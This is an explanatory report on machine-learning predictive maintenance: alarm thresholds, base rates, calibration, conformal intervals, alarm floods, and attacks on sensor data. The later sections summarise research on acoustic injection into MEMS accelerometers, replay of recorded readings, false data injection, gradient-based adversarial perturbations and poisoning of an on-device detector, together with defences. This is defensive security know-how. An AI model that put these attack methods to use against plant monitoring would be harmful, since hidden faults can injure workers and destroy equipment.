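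A small model can perform at least as well as a larger one. On unseen CWRU bearings, Vieira and colleagues got 85.1% from a random forest, a collection of simple decision trees, and 74.5% from the neural network. The forest also did better on the HUST data, but the network did better on Ottawa and Paderborn. Goodarzi and colleagues found that simpler methods based on selected features beat neural networks on four of seven tasks when conditions changed, and many of the best ones used fewer than 20 features. However, these models were small from the start, so the results do not show what a large network loses when developers compress it.

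Ūselis and colleagues reported good accuracy for their compressed motor-fault model, but they trained and tested it on one laboratory motor. Test data taken from the same recordings as the training data would be even less suitable for measuring how much accuracy is lost through compression. In the Paderborn experiment, three ways of preparing the signal all scored between 98.6% and 100% on held-back parts of the training recordings, but only 54%, 61% and 77% on unseen bearings. Such a test could also hide a real difference between a full-size network and its 8-bit version, so developers need to compare the two on bearings that were not used to train either.

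## Turning a model's score into an alarm

Even a model that works well on unseen bearings produces only a score, so someone has to choose the threshold for an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but raises more false alarms. The right choice depends on how rare faults are and the consequences of each response.

### When most alarms are false

Take a plant that checks 500 motors once a day. A motor has a developing fault on one machine-day in 1,000, where a machine-day is one motor on one day. The model detects 95% of these faulty machine-days and raises a false alarm on 1% of the healthy ones. On an average day, that gives

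real alarms = 500 × 0.001 × 0.95 = 0.475

false alarms = 500 × 0.999 × 0.01 = 4.995

share of alarms that are real = 0.475 / (0.475 + 4.995) = 8.7%

The plant gets about five false alarms a day and one real alarm every two days. Most alarms are false because healthy machine-days outnumber faulty ones by 999 to 1, so the 1% of healthy machine-days that trigger an alarm far outnumber the 95% of faulty ones that do.

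The table also shows a lower and a higher threshold for the same model. It assumes that scores for healthy motors and scores for faulty motors each follow a bell curve, and that the two curves have the same width.

| Threshold | Faults detected | False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Faulty machine-days missed a year | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 25 | 2 | 1.9% |
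| Middle | 95% | 1% | 5 | 9 | 8.7% |
| High | 81% | 0.1% | 0.5 | 35 | 45% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The AUROC used in the bearing tests is the area under this curve. In this example it is about 99.8%, whichever threshold the plant chooses and however rare faults are. That makes AUROC useful for comparing models, but a plant cannot use it alone to work out how many of its alarms will be real. The tuned Paderborn model, with a 60% false-alarm rate, would raise about 300 false alarms a day in this plant.

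Accuracy is even less useful when faults are rare. As Vieira and colleagues point out, a program that never raises an alarm is right whenever the machine is healthy. Here it would be 99.9% accurate, compared with 99.0% for the model at its middle threshold. Accuracy also weights missed faults and false alarms equally, although a missed fault usually costs much more. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to compare an AI system's false positives with the base rate of true positives, as was done above.

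### Requiring several alarms in a row

A common way to reduce false alarms is to require several high scores in a row before raising an alarm. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019), which concerns business processes, describes a system that raises an alarm only after the predicted risk has stayed above the threshold for a set number of consecutive events. If the model's errors on different days were independent, requiring high scores on two consecutive days would cut false alarms to 0.01% of healthy machine-days (0.01 × 0.01) and still detect about 90% of faults present on both days (0.95 × 0.95).

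However, a false alarm often has a lasting cause, such as a loose sensor or a new mounting. The last two columns of the table assume that a healthy motor with a false alarm today has a 50% chance of another tomorrow.

| Alarms required in a row | False alarms a day, independent errors | Alarms that are real | False alarms a day, repeated errors | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8.7% | 5 | 8.7% |
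| 2 | 0.05 | 90% | 2.5 | 15% |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 99.9% | 1.2 | 26% |

In the worst case, the same five motors cause the five false alarms every day, so waiting removes none of them. Similarly, if the model cannot recognise one type of fault, it will miss that fault every day until the motor fails, no matter how high its average daily detection rate is.

*Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) examined detectors that compare a system's measurements with predicted values. Even with no attack under way, prediction errors were correlated from one moment to the next, so false-alarm rates calculated by assuming independent errors were wrong. The researchers instead simulated the system for a long time at many thresholds and counted the false alarms at each. A plant could test thresholds in the same way on long recordings from machines it knows to be healthy.

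*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested software that flags a remaining-life estimate for human review when it departs too far from earlier estimates for the same simulated jet engine. The researchers set the limit to flag 5% of normal estimates, but one version flagged 14%. Consecutive estimates shared 29 of their 30 cycles of data. The software also left flagged estimates out of the engine's history, so one false alarm could start a run of them. When the researchers treated each engine's whole history as a single example, the rate fell to 3.4%. This method needs at least 19 complete histories for a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target, which could be hard to collect at a plant with only a few similar machines.

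Waiting before raising an alarm works best against brief disturbances. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) cites intensive-care research in which a 14-second delay halved false alarms. But waiting also delays real warnings. If a system requires three daily alarms in a row, the warning comes at least two days later, which is acceptable for a bearing that wears out over weeks but too late for a fault that develops in hours.

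### Setting the threshold by cost

Suppose an action costs *C* and is certain to prevent a failure that would cost *F*. If the probability of failure without the action is *p*, acting pays on average when

*p* × *F* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *F*

If a failure costs $100,000, a $2,000 inspection is worth its cost when the probability of failure is above 2%, and a $50,000 shutdown only when it is above 50%. At the middle threshold, an alarm in the 500-motor plant means an 8.7% chance of a fault. If every such fault would lead to failure, the expected loss per alarm is about $8,700. This justifies the inspection but not the shutdown, so a plant needs a separate threshold for each action.

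A second alarm the next day could change the decision. If errors are independent, the probability rises to 90% and the shutdown is worth its cost. If false alarms tend to repeat as in the table, the probability rises only to 15%, and a plant that wrongly assumed independence would spend $50,000 on an unjustified shutdown.

The formula also holds only if the action always works. If an inspection finds only half of the faults, its threshold doubles to 4%. Severe consequences lower the threshold. At a loss of $150 million, roughly the property damage at Deer Park, a $2,000 inspection pays for itself even if the chance of preventing such a loss is 1 in 75,000. The calculation should also count injuries, including those that happen during maintenance.

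The time staff spend reviewing alarms also costs money. Arunkumar and colleagues assume that a missed failure costs $50,000, a needless maintenance job $200, and half an hour of a planner's time $45. With these figures, maintenance is worth doing when the probability of failure is above about 0.4%. A plant with similar costs should accept many false alarms, as long as staff keep responding to alarms.

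The formula requires a probability, and a model's score may not be one, even if it lies between 0 and 1. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often faults occur, so that about 10% of the machines it gives a 10% chance of a fault have one. Training on laboratory data can make a model poorly calibrated for the plant. If half the training examples are faulty, an alarm with the 95% and 1% rates above is correct 99% of the time in that data, and the model may learn to output 99%. In the plant, the same alarm is correct 8.7% of the time. Treating the 99% as the true probability would justify a shutdown.

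To correct the score, engineers need to know how often faults occur in their own plant, which is hard to estimate from a handful of failures. If faults were one-fifth as common as assumed, only 1.9% of alarms would be real, and even the $2,000 inspection would cost slightly more than it saved on average.

### How far to trust a remaining-life estimate

Estimates of remaining useful life need a similar check, because a planner who reads "70 cycles left" has to know whether the machine could fail after 40. Researchers often study this with C-MAPSS (Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation), NASA's simulator of a large turbofan engine, and four public datasets made with it. Each record tracks 21 sensor measurements and three operating settings for one engine, which starts healthy and begins to degrade at a random point. Training records continue until the engine fails, while test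 records stop earlier, and the model has to estimate how many cycles remain.

Javanmardi and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Remaining Useful Lifetime Estimation*, used these data to test conformal prediction, which turns a model's past errors into a range around each new estimate. The basic method builds a 90% interval in four steps:

1. Set aside some engines with known failure times for calibration, and train the model on the others.
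2. Compare the model's estimates for the calibration engines with their true remaining lives, and record the size of each error, whether the estimate was too high or too low.
3. Sort the *n* errors from smallest to largest, and take the one at position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. Call it *q*.
4. For each new engine, report the model's estimate plus or minus *q*.

*q* is the 90th smallest of 99 errors, one from each calibration engine. If a new engine is like the calibration engines, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than *q* is at least 90%. This holds for any model and any distribution of errors, but an inaccurate model produces a wider interval.

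On the simplest C-MAPSS dataset, Arunkumar and colleagues obtained a 90% interval of plus or minus 27.9 cycles. An estimate of 70 cycles of remaining life therefore means roughly 42 to 98. A planner who needs 20 cycles to arrange a repair and plans by the lower end of the interval has to act when the estimate falls to about 48. If the estimates are right on average, this loses an average of about 28 cycles of useful life per repair.

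The guarantee is an average over many cases, so coverage can fall below 90% for some kinds of machine. If one engine in ten is near failure, 90% intervals could be wrong for every one of those engines and still meet the guarantee by being right for the rest. Javanmardi and Hüllermeier found that estimates on C-MAPSS became more accurate as engines approached failure, so an interval of constant width is wider than necessary near failure. In their tests, intervals that varied in width with the expected difficulty of each case often performed better, especially when operating conditions changed.

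The guarantee also requires exchangeability, which means the calibration cases and the new case could be put in any order without changing their joint probability. Domain shift breaks this condition. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and a repair or a new operating speed doubles their size. An interval that used to contain the true remaining life 90% of the time would then contain it only 59% of the time, but its displayed width would not change.

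Drift and other changes over time cause the same problem. Javanmardi and Hüllermeier gave more weight to calibration cases recorded at a similar point in time. On average, this produced the best coverage of the methods they compared. However, the coverage the method can guarantee falls when the cases are not exchangeable. Weighting also needs calibration cases that resemble the new one, and a plant may have none for a machine it has just rebuilt.

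An attacker who alters the sensor readings deliberately breaks the condition. If false readings raise the estimate for a failing engine from 20 cycles to 80, the basic method's interval shifts from 0–48 cycles to 52–108. The new estimate looks as reliable to the planner as any other, although Arunkumar and colleagues stress that the coverage guarantee no longer applies.

### Too many alarms

The cost calculation assumes that somebody responds to each alarm, but frequent false alarms make this less likely. A U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2011) statement describes a leak of methyl chloride, a toxic gas, at a DuPont plant. A safety disc burst and triggered an alarm, but after a history of false alarms, the operators saw it as a nuisance they could safely ignore. About 2,000 pounds of gas had escaped by the time a separate air monitor alerted staff, five days after production began. In the 500-motor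 example, if staff ignored a third of the alarms at random, the share of faulty machine-days that led to a response would fall from 95% to 63%.

Staff can also miss alarms because there are too many to read. Industry guidance defines an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one control-room operator. Five false alarms a day is far below that, but the number rises if the model runs more often. If it checked 500 motors every ten minutes with the same 1% false-alarm rate, it would produce about 720 false alarms a day, or five every ten minutes, which is half the limit.

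The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) shows how dangerous a flood of alarms can be. Two workers died in the fire in September 2022, after liquid naphtha overflowed into the refinery's fuel-gas system. The control system had recorded more than 3,700 alarms in nearly 12 hours. At 6:10 p.m., a high-priority alarm warned that a drum was filling with liquid, but an operator did not radio the workers outside until 6:17. In those seven minutes, the console received 55 alarms. The most frequent alarm that evening, which once sounded 22 times in a minute, could have helped operators find the source of the liquid, but investigators found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it.

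These alarms came from conventional equipment, not machine-learning models, and maintenance planners usually have more time than control-room operators. But a model that sends its alarms to the control room still adds to the operators' workload.

The drum alarm was colour-coded by priority, but this did not prevent the delay. Some experimental evidence suggests that prioritising alarms helps. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant. During an alarm flood, the group with prioritised alarms made fewer errors than the other group (*p* = 0.034), although both groups triggered a similar number of alarms. With few alarms, the error rates did not differ significantly. This evidence is weak because the researchers compared the groups on about 30 measures, so they could expect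 one or two differences of this size by chance.

Removing repeated alarms is probably more effective. In the 75 minutes before the Toledo fire, six of the 203 active alarm points produced 47% of the alarms. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that delays and deadbands would have made the flood of alarms more manageable. A deadband keeps an alarm active until the reading falls clearly below the limit. For example, if a vibration alarm starts at 7 mm/s and clears only below 6 mm/s, a reading that hovers around 7 raises one alarm instead of dozens.

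Monthly averages can hide alarm floods. A widely used industry standard recommends that an alarm system spend less than about 1% of its time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. That allows up to 7.2 hours in a 30-day month, which could all fall in one shift. The Toledo refinery met the standard's targets in most months of 2022. It has since begun measuring floods daily as well as monthly, according to a later U.S. Chemical Safety Board summary. A plant with a predictive-maintenance model also needs daily counts, because a cold morning or a faulty software update can affect hundreds of motors at once. An average of five false alarms a day could mean 150 on one day and none for the rest of the month.

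## Falsified sensor readings

The alarm thresholds and intervals described so far work only if sensor readings reflect the machine's real condition. An attacker who can change the readings might hide a developing fault so that the machine runs until it breaks, or fake a fault on a healthy machine to cause a needless shutdown or repair.

Inventing a fault is usually easier than hiding one. An attacker can do it to any machine at any time, and a few false readings may be enough to trigger a work order. To hide a fault, the attacker needs a machine that is already failing or a way to damage one. The attacker also has to keep the readings false until the machine breaks, which can take weeks for a worn bearing. Repeated false alarms can help hide a fault, because staff who have learned to ignore a machine's alarms, as the operators at the DuPont plant had, may also ignore a real one.

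### Where an attacker can change a reading

An attacker can falsify a reading at the sensing element by changing what the sensor physically measures, for example by warming a temperature probe. The electronics work correctly but send a misleading value. The attacker normally has to get close to each sensor to do this.

An attacker who can intercept the radio or cable messages between a sensor and the gateway can alter the readings or replace new messages with old ones. Malicious software on the gateway can change the readings of every machine the gateway serves. It can also change the model's output directly, so an attacker who controls the gateway may not need to falsify any readings. False readings are harder to notice than altered output, though, because the model's scores then agree with the trend charts and the historian.

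Researchers have falsified sensor readings on real equipment. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings from a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore, built for research, where a team carried out 36 attacks over four days. One attack manipulated a tank's level-sensor readings and switched off a pump to try to make the tank overflow. These attacks targeted the plant's control system, not a maintenance model.

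### Sound that a sensor reports as vibration

Many low-cost vibration sensors contain a MEMS (micro-electromechanical systems) accelerometer, a chip with a tiny mass on springs. When the chip moves, the mass lags behind, and the chip converts this displacement into an acceleration reading. Sound also pushes on the mass, normally too weakly to matter. But when the sound is near the mass's resonant frequency, the small pushes build up into a large movement, which the chip converts into a false acceleration reading.

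In 2017, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, in *WALNUT*, described the effect with a simple formula:

reading = true acceleration + *a* × cos(2π*Ft* + *φ*)

Here *F* is the frequency of the sound, *t* is time and *φ* sets the timing of the sound wave. The size of the false signal, *a*, depends on how loud the sound is at the sensor and how close *F* is to the resonant frequency. The team checked the formula by shaking an accelerometer 70 times a second while playing a much higher tone. The output was the sum of the two signals.

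A well-designed chip filters out the false signal, because the resonant frequency is usually far above the vibrations the chip is meant to measure. The team found two common weaknesses. In some chips, the filter lets part of the signal through, and sampling then makes it appear as a lower frequency, just as ringing at 2,950 Hz looked like vibration at 50 Hz in the earlier example. In others, the mass moves too far for the amplifier, so the amplifier cuts off the signal's peaks unevenly and leaves a constant offset that no later filter removes.

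The team tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers by playing sound at about 110 decibels from a speaker 10 cm away. Fifteen models gave fluctuating false readings, 13 gave constant ones, and three gave neither. Each affected model's largest false reading was between 0.13 g and 7.9 g. Two chips of the same model always behaved alike, so an attacker could buy a copy and study it instead of the one in the plant.

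CISA's *MEMS Accelerometer Hardware Design Flaws (Update A)* (2017) reports that four of the five manufacturers confirmed the flaw and that an attacker would probably need to be close to the device. An outside researcher quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Smartphone Accelerometers Can Be Fooled by Sound Waves* called the flaw "not something that would keep me awake at night".

A later study explains why a steady false reading is hard to maintain. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Injected and Delivered*, tested 25 consumer devices with built-in motion sensors. Sound affected 23 of them, and the team could influence the behaviour of 17. The main difficulty was that a sensor's sampling rate drifts slightly. If the sound's frequency is about *n* times the sampling rate, then

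shift in the false signal's frequency = *n* × drift in the sampling rate

For sound at 20,000 Hz and 200 samples a second, *n* is 100, so a drift of 0.01 Hz in the sampling rate moves the false signal by 1 Hz. This drift disrupts an attack that needs a constant reading, such as a false tilt. It matters less in an attack on a vibration monitor, because a fluctuating reading looks like vibration. The dairy plant's sensor node, which separates frequencies about 3.3 Hz apart, might not detect a 1 Hz shift.

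Two laboratory tests come closer to industrial monitoring. In one, reported in *Theoretical and Experimental Study on Nonlinear Failure of an MEMS Accelerometer*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) played two tones at once at 115 decibels. The accelerometer's response included a signal at the difference between the two frequencies. That frequency was low enough to pass the filter, and the signal produced a false reading of up to 4.4 m/s², or about 0.45 g.

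In *Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector* (2024), Ino, Yoshida and colleagues mounted one of the accelerometer models from the 2017 tests on a pair of small cooling fans. A weight on one fan's blade caused an abnormal peak in the vibration spectrum at about 2.9 Hz. With only the healthy fan running, the team used sound to produce a similar peak, and they could choose its frequency and height. Inaudible ultrasound also affected the sensor, though less strongly. The team then used the false readings to corrupt an anomaly detector's training.

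Neither test used a finished industrial vibration sensor on a working machine, so the risk to a plant is uncertain. The size of the false reading depends heavily on the sensor's enclosure. In the 2017 study, one chip gave false readings of up to 1.9 g when bare, 2 g inside one phone and 0.4 g inside another. In open air, sound pressure also roughly halves each time the distance doubles, so moving the speaker from 10 cm to 3.2 m would reduce the false reading to about 1/32 of its original size, though a more powerful speaker could make up some of the difference. The studies also did not test sensors that use a piezoelectric crystal instead of a MEMS chip, as many industrial sensors do.

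Sound is also poorly suited to hiding a fault. It adds to the true vibration, so it could cancel a fault's vibration only by closely matching it with the opposite sign. Loud sound might drown out a faint early fault, but it would also raise the overall vibration, which could trigger an alarm.

### Replaying normal readings

The best-known precedent for hiding damage is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that had infected controllers at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. Stuxnet recorded sensor readings during normal operation and played them back to the monitoring system while it drove the centrifuges outside their safe operating conditions. It did not target a maintenance model, but a model that received the replayed readings would probably have classified the centrifuges as healthy, because the readings came from healthy centrifuges.

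Stuxnet also caused the damage it concealed, so the attackers did not need an existing fault to hide. Checking that each reading is within its normal range cannot detect a replay, but replayed readings do not respond to changes in the plant. If operators increase a pump's flow and its vibration readings stay exactly the same, the readings may be a replay. Noise that repeats exactly is another sign of replay.

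There appears to be no public record of a real attack on a predictive-maintenance model. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because a plant that received false readings might record only an unexplained breakdown. Researchers therefore take their examples from elsewhere, and some of these are wrong. *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning* (Mode, Calyam and Hoque, 2019) lists the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States as an attack with false data. The official US-Canadian investigation found no evidence of an attack and blamed overgrown trees and failed alarm software, among other causes. The paper also repeats a suggestion that a sound device might have caused two Boeing 737 Max crashes. Investigators attributed those crashes to faulty readings from a single sensor and to the flight-control software that relied on it.

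### Small changes to many readings

An attacker on the link or in the gateway can change numbers directly, without manipulating anything physical. Researchers call this false data injection. If *x* is a true reading and *f* is the attacker's change, the model receives

*z* = *x* + *f*, with *z* between the sensor's normal minimum and maximum

The limits matter because a value outside them would fail a basic check for broken sensors.

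Mode and colleagues tested false data injection on the simplest C-MAPSS dataset of simulated jet engines. They changed the readings of only three of the 21 sensors, two for temperature and one for pressure. The changes were either a constant 0.02% of the reading or a random 0.01% to 0.05%. The changes began after 130 cycles, around when the engines start to degrade, and lasted either 20 cycles or until the engine failed.

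The table shows results for two kinds of model on 37 engines. A convolutional neural network (CNN) detects short patterns in the readings, while a gated recurrent unit (GRU) processes the cycles in order and carries information forward from earlier ones. Each figure is a root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, measured in cycles of remaining life.

| Attack | CNN error | GRU error |
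|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Constant change, 20 cycles | 31.5 | 17.6 |
| Random change, 20 cycles | 46.9 | 19.3 |
| Constant change, until failure | 85.1 | 35.4 |
| Random change, until failure | 139.2 | 43.8 |

For one engine, the attack made the GRU's estimate jump to around 200 cycles while the true remaining life was below 100 and falling, so a planner could easily have postponed maintenance. The CNN's estimate jumped above the value it had given when the engine was new, which a planner would be more likely to question. After the 20-cycle attack, the estimates took more than 45 cycles to recover because each one depends on a long window of past readings.

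It is unclear why such small changes would cause such large errors, since the simulated readings already contain random noise that the same models tolerate well. The study is better evidence that remaining-life models can be fragile than that a 0.05% change would mislead a particular plant's model.

The team assumed that the attacker had a device on the aircraft's internal data network that could replace sensor readings, and knew the sensors' limits and roughly when engines begin to degrade. The attacker did not need to know anything about the model. The team ran the attack only on the dataset.

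### Using the model's own gradient

An attacker who knows the model can choose the changes more effectively. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen to make the model give a wrong output. The usual methods rely on the gradient, which measures how much the model's error would change if each input rose slightly. The simplest method moves every input by the same small amount *ε*, up or down, whichever increases the error:

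*x*′ = *x* + *ε* × sign(gradient of the error at *x*)

If *ε* is small, the error grows by about *ε* times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. This sum can be large because the model has many inputs. A model that uses 14 sensors over 80 cycles has 1,120 inputs. If changing each input by one unit altered the error by only 0.05 cycles, changing all of them by 0.3 could add about 17 cycles (1,120 × 0.05 × 0.3). The effects add up because every change pushes the error in the same direction, whereas random changes would mostly cancel out.

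Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*, tried this on the same engine dataset, with *ε* = 0.3 on a normalised scale. They tested a CNN, a GRU and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which, like the GRU, keeps a running memory. The single-step method increased the three models' errors by 194% to 234%. An iterative version, which takes many smaller steps within the same overall limit, increased them by 394% to 451%.

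The attack was designed to increase the error in either direction, so it raised some estimates of remaining life and lowered others. An attacker who wants to hide a fault needs estimates that are too high. For one engine, the attacked GRU's estimate stayed almost constant for more than 100 cycles before it began to fall, which would have made the engine look healthy for too long.

These calculations require the model's internal parameters, which an attacker may not have. However, changes calculated for one model often cause errors in another. The table shows the errors that Mode and Hoque measured when they used the iterative method on one model and gave the altered readings to the others.

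| Model used to calculate the changes | CNN error | LSTM error | GRU error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 7.9 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| CNN | – | 28.5 | 24.1 |
| LSTM | 31.1 | – | 18.7 |
| GRU | 30.5 | 19.5 | – |

All three models had learned from the same data, which makes transfer easier. *DODEM* (Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli, 2023) tested whether an attack could work without that data. It used a CNN trained on one C-MAPSS dataset to calculate changes to the sensor readings, then used those changes against models trained on another. In one case, the average error was 79.9 cycles, compared with 46.7 when the CNN had trained on the same data as its targets. So keeping the training data secret may offer little protection. But all four C-MAPSS datasets come from one simulator, and an attack based on data from a different type of machine might be much less effective.

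Arunkumar and colleagues cite research on universal perturbations, which are fixed patterns that mislead a model on many inputs. An attacker using one does not have to calculate a new change for each input.

None of these studies altered readings on a physical machine. An attacker in a plant would have to change the readings as they arrived, and would need access to a whole window of data from many sensors. If the model receives features such as RMS and kurtosis, the attacker would have to alter the waveform so that the features changed as intended, or alter the features after the sensor node had calculated them. Mode and Hoque describe their changes as hard to detect because the altered readings often stay within the sensors' normal limits, but they did not test the changes against a detector.

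### Defences and their costs

Authentication protects the link between the sensor and the gateway. The sensor calculates a short code from each message and a secret key, and the gateway uses the key to check that nobody has changed the message. Each message also needs a counter, because an attacker could otherwise replay an old message with a valid code. A 16-byte code would make a 24-byte message of six features two-thirds longer, and sending the longer message uses more battery power. Staff also have to install and replace keys on every sensor. Authentication cannot detect interference from sound, because the sensor attaches a valid code to whatever it measures. It also does not help if malicious software in the gateway changes the readings after the check.

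Better hardware can resist sound, but some remedies conflict with vibration monitoring. Trippel and colleagues suggest stronger filters, amplifiers that tolerate larger signals, and foam around the chip, though foam takes up space and can trap heat. They also tested two software changes that alter when the chip samples, so that the false signal averages out. These worked only against fluctuating false readings and only where software could control the sampling. Both the filters and the averaging depend on the real motion being much slower than the chip's resonance. Most resonances in the 2017 tests lay between about 2 and 11 kHz, which overlaps the range where Vieira and colleagues found most of the relevant vibration from damaged bearings. Removing the false signal could therefore also remove the evidence of an early fault.

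Comparing different kinds of sensor can expose false readings wherever in the system they are introduced. A failing bearing may affect a motor's temperature and current as well as its vibration, so an attacker has to falsify all three consistently. *Discussing the Feasibility of Acoustic Sensors for Side Channel-aided Industrial Intrusion Detection* (2019) examined attacks on a pump system during which the reported values were indistinguishable from normal operation, much like Stuxnet's replay. A separate acoustic sensor still picked up a difference. One attack made the running pump louder at high frequencies, and another changed the sound while the pump was idle.

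The extra sensor helps only if the attacker cannot falsify its readings too, so they should go through a separate gateway. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) reports that systems with several sensors remain vulnerable to attacks that combine methods. Comparing readings also causes false alarms when a sensor comes loose or the process changes. In the 500-motor plant, a check with a 1% false-alarm rate would add about five alarms a day.

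Outlier detection uses an anomaly score to flag altered readings and needs no new hardware. Gungor and colleagues tested two such methods on altered C-MAPSS readings, using 37 features of the sensor data. They measured performance with F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to detecting attacks than to avoiding false alarms. The better method averaged 89% and the other 63%. On one dataset, the better method scored 98% when 20% of the test data was altered, but 78% when only 1% was.

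A plant would probably get worse results. Attacks are likely to affect far less than 1% of its data, so nearly all the detector's alarms would be false. Gungor and colleagues also reported the score from the best of several settings, and a plant with no examples of attacks could not tell which setting was best. The altered readings were designed to mislead only the remaining-life model, but an attacker who knew about the detector could try to evade it too. The team cites earlier research that bypassed ten detection methods.

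Adversarial training adds altered readings with correct labels to the training data so the model learns to resist them. In the same study, it reduced the error on altered data by 40% on average but made the models significantly less accurate on normal data. This is a serious drawback if attacks are rare, because most of the plant's data is then normal. The team therefore kept both versions of each model and used the detector to choose between them. On mixtures of normal and altered data, this reduced the error by an average of 21% to 49% compared with the ordinary model, depending on the dataset and attack. However, the device has to run the detector and store two models. The team used a computer with 16 GB of memory, about 60,000 times as much as the microcontroller that ran the motor-fault model.

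Tests of these defences can suffer from data leakage too. Mustafa and colleagues trained intrusion detectors on altered samples and reported 95% accuracy on the attack recordings from the water-treatment plant. But they made the altered samples from the same recordings, so the detectors had indirectly learned from the test data. The recordings were also 88% normal, so a program that never reported an attack would have been 88% accurate.

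## Corrupted training data

The false readings described so far mislead a model that has already been trained, and the harm ends once the readings are accurate again. Training a model on false readings does lasting harm, because the model can then make wrong predictions even from accurate readings. Training data can also be corrupted without an attacker, when a machine wears while the model is still learning from it.

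### Why plants retrain their models

Plants retrain models to cope with drift, which can otherwise cause persistent false alarms. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends suspending anomaly decisions when the data change and retraining on data from the new conditions. This stops the false alarms but leaves the machine unmonitored during the pause. It also assumes that the new conditions are healthy, although a shift in vibration can come from a bearing that has begun to fail as well as from a switch to a thicker fluid.

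Not retraining the model also has risks. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) cites a test plant whose signals changed so much between two sets of recordings that a detector trained on the older set was useless on the newer one.

*Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?* (Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and Cruz, 2023) compares retraining on a schedule with retraining when a monitoring tool detects a change. It also compares training on the full history with training on a sliding window of recent data. Corrupted data stay in the full history, though newer data dilute them. A sliding window eventually drops them, along with the early healthy readings. A model retrained this way can also forget conditions that later return, such as a pump's lower speed in summer, a problem that *Lifelong Continual Learning for Anomaly Detection*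 (2023) examines.

### Learning wear as normal

Suppose a healthy motor vibrates at 2.0 mm/s, and wear then adds 0.02 mm/s every day. The alarm limit is 1.5 times the average vibration over the previous 30 days, as in the earlier example of an adapting baseline.

| Day | Vibration (mm/s) | Average of previous 30 days | Alarm limit | Vibration ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.00 |
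| 30 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 1.14 |
| 50 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 1.08 |
| 250 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 1.05 |

The vibration reaches 3.5 times its healthy level and no alarm sounds. If it rises by *s* a day, the average of the previous *N* days lags behind the current reading by

gap = *s* × (*N* + 1) / 2

Here the gap settles at 0.31 mm/s. As the vibration grows, that fixed gap becomes a smaller fraction of it, so the readings look more normal as the motor gets worse. To trigger the alarm, the vibration would have to rise by about 0.095 mm/s a day, almost five times as fast.

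A fixed limit of 3.0 mm/s, based on the healthy motor, would raise the alarm on day 51. A 180-day average would raise it on day 71, but the alarm would stop after day 170 because the average would have risen close to the current readings. Leaving readings that raised an alarm out of the average would prevent this, but it would not help the 30-day average, which never raises an alarm.

More complex detectors have the same weakness. An autoencoder retrained on last month's readings learns to reconstruct the wear in them, so continual retraining can erase the gradual rise in anomaly score that would reveal the wear. *Autoencoder-based Condition Monitoring and Anomaly Detection Method for Rotating Machines* (2021) trained an autoencoder only on healthy data and left it unchanged, and the anomaly score rose gradually as the bearings degraded.

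### Poisoning a detector that learns on the device

Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from so that the model later fails in the way an attacker wants. Manufacturers use on-device learning, in which a device trains its model after installation, because a model trained in a laboratory may not suit the machine it monitors. On-device learning is a convenient target because the training happens after installation, often without anyone checking the data.

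In the 2024 fan experiment, Ino and colleagues attacked a detector designed for small devices. It contains several small autoencoders, one for each normal pattern of vibration. During a training phase, the user runs the machine in its normal modes. If the readings move far enough from those already learned, the detector treats this as a new mode and trains another autoencoder. When monitoring begins, it calculates

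score = the smallest reconstruction error among the autoencoders

and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. An extra autoencoder can only lower the score, so a single one trained on false readings can hide a fault.

The rig was the pair of cooling fans described earlier. In the normal state, only the unweighted fan ran, and in the abnormal state, only the fan with a weight on its blade ran. The accelerometer took 100 readings a second, and the detector received the frequency spectrum of 800 readings at a time.

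Without an attack, the detector learned the healthy fan's vibration and later classified the weighted fan as abnormal. In the attack, the healthy fan again ran throughout training, but once the detector had learned its vibration, the team played a tone of about 2,807 Hz that made the accelerometer register a peak like the weighted fan's. The detector treated this as a new normal mode and trained a second autoencoder on it. After the team switched off the sound and started monitoring, the detector classified both fans as normal.

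The sensor readings were accurate when the detector missed the fault, so checking the sensors at that point would have found nothing wrong. The attacker had to be near the sensor during training and know what the future fault would look like, but did not need access to the device's software or network. In an earlier test, the same team fooled a version with only one autoencoder.

The team tested only one fault on one small rig, set the alarm threshold by hand, and ran the detector on a PC instead of an edge device. Bearing faults would probably be harder to imitate than a weighted fan blade because they can change many parts of the spectrum at once. However, an intermittent fault during training could have the same effect as an attack.

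### Moving the baseline in small steps

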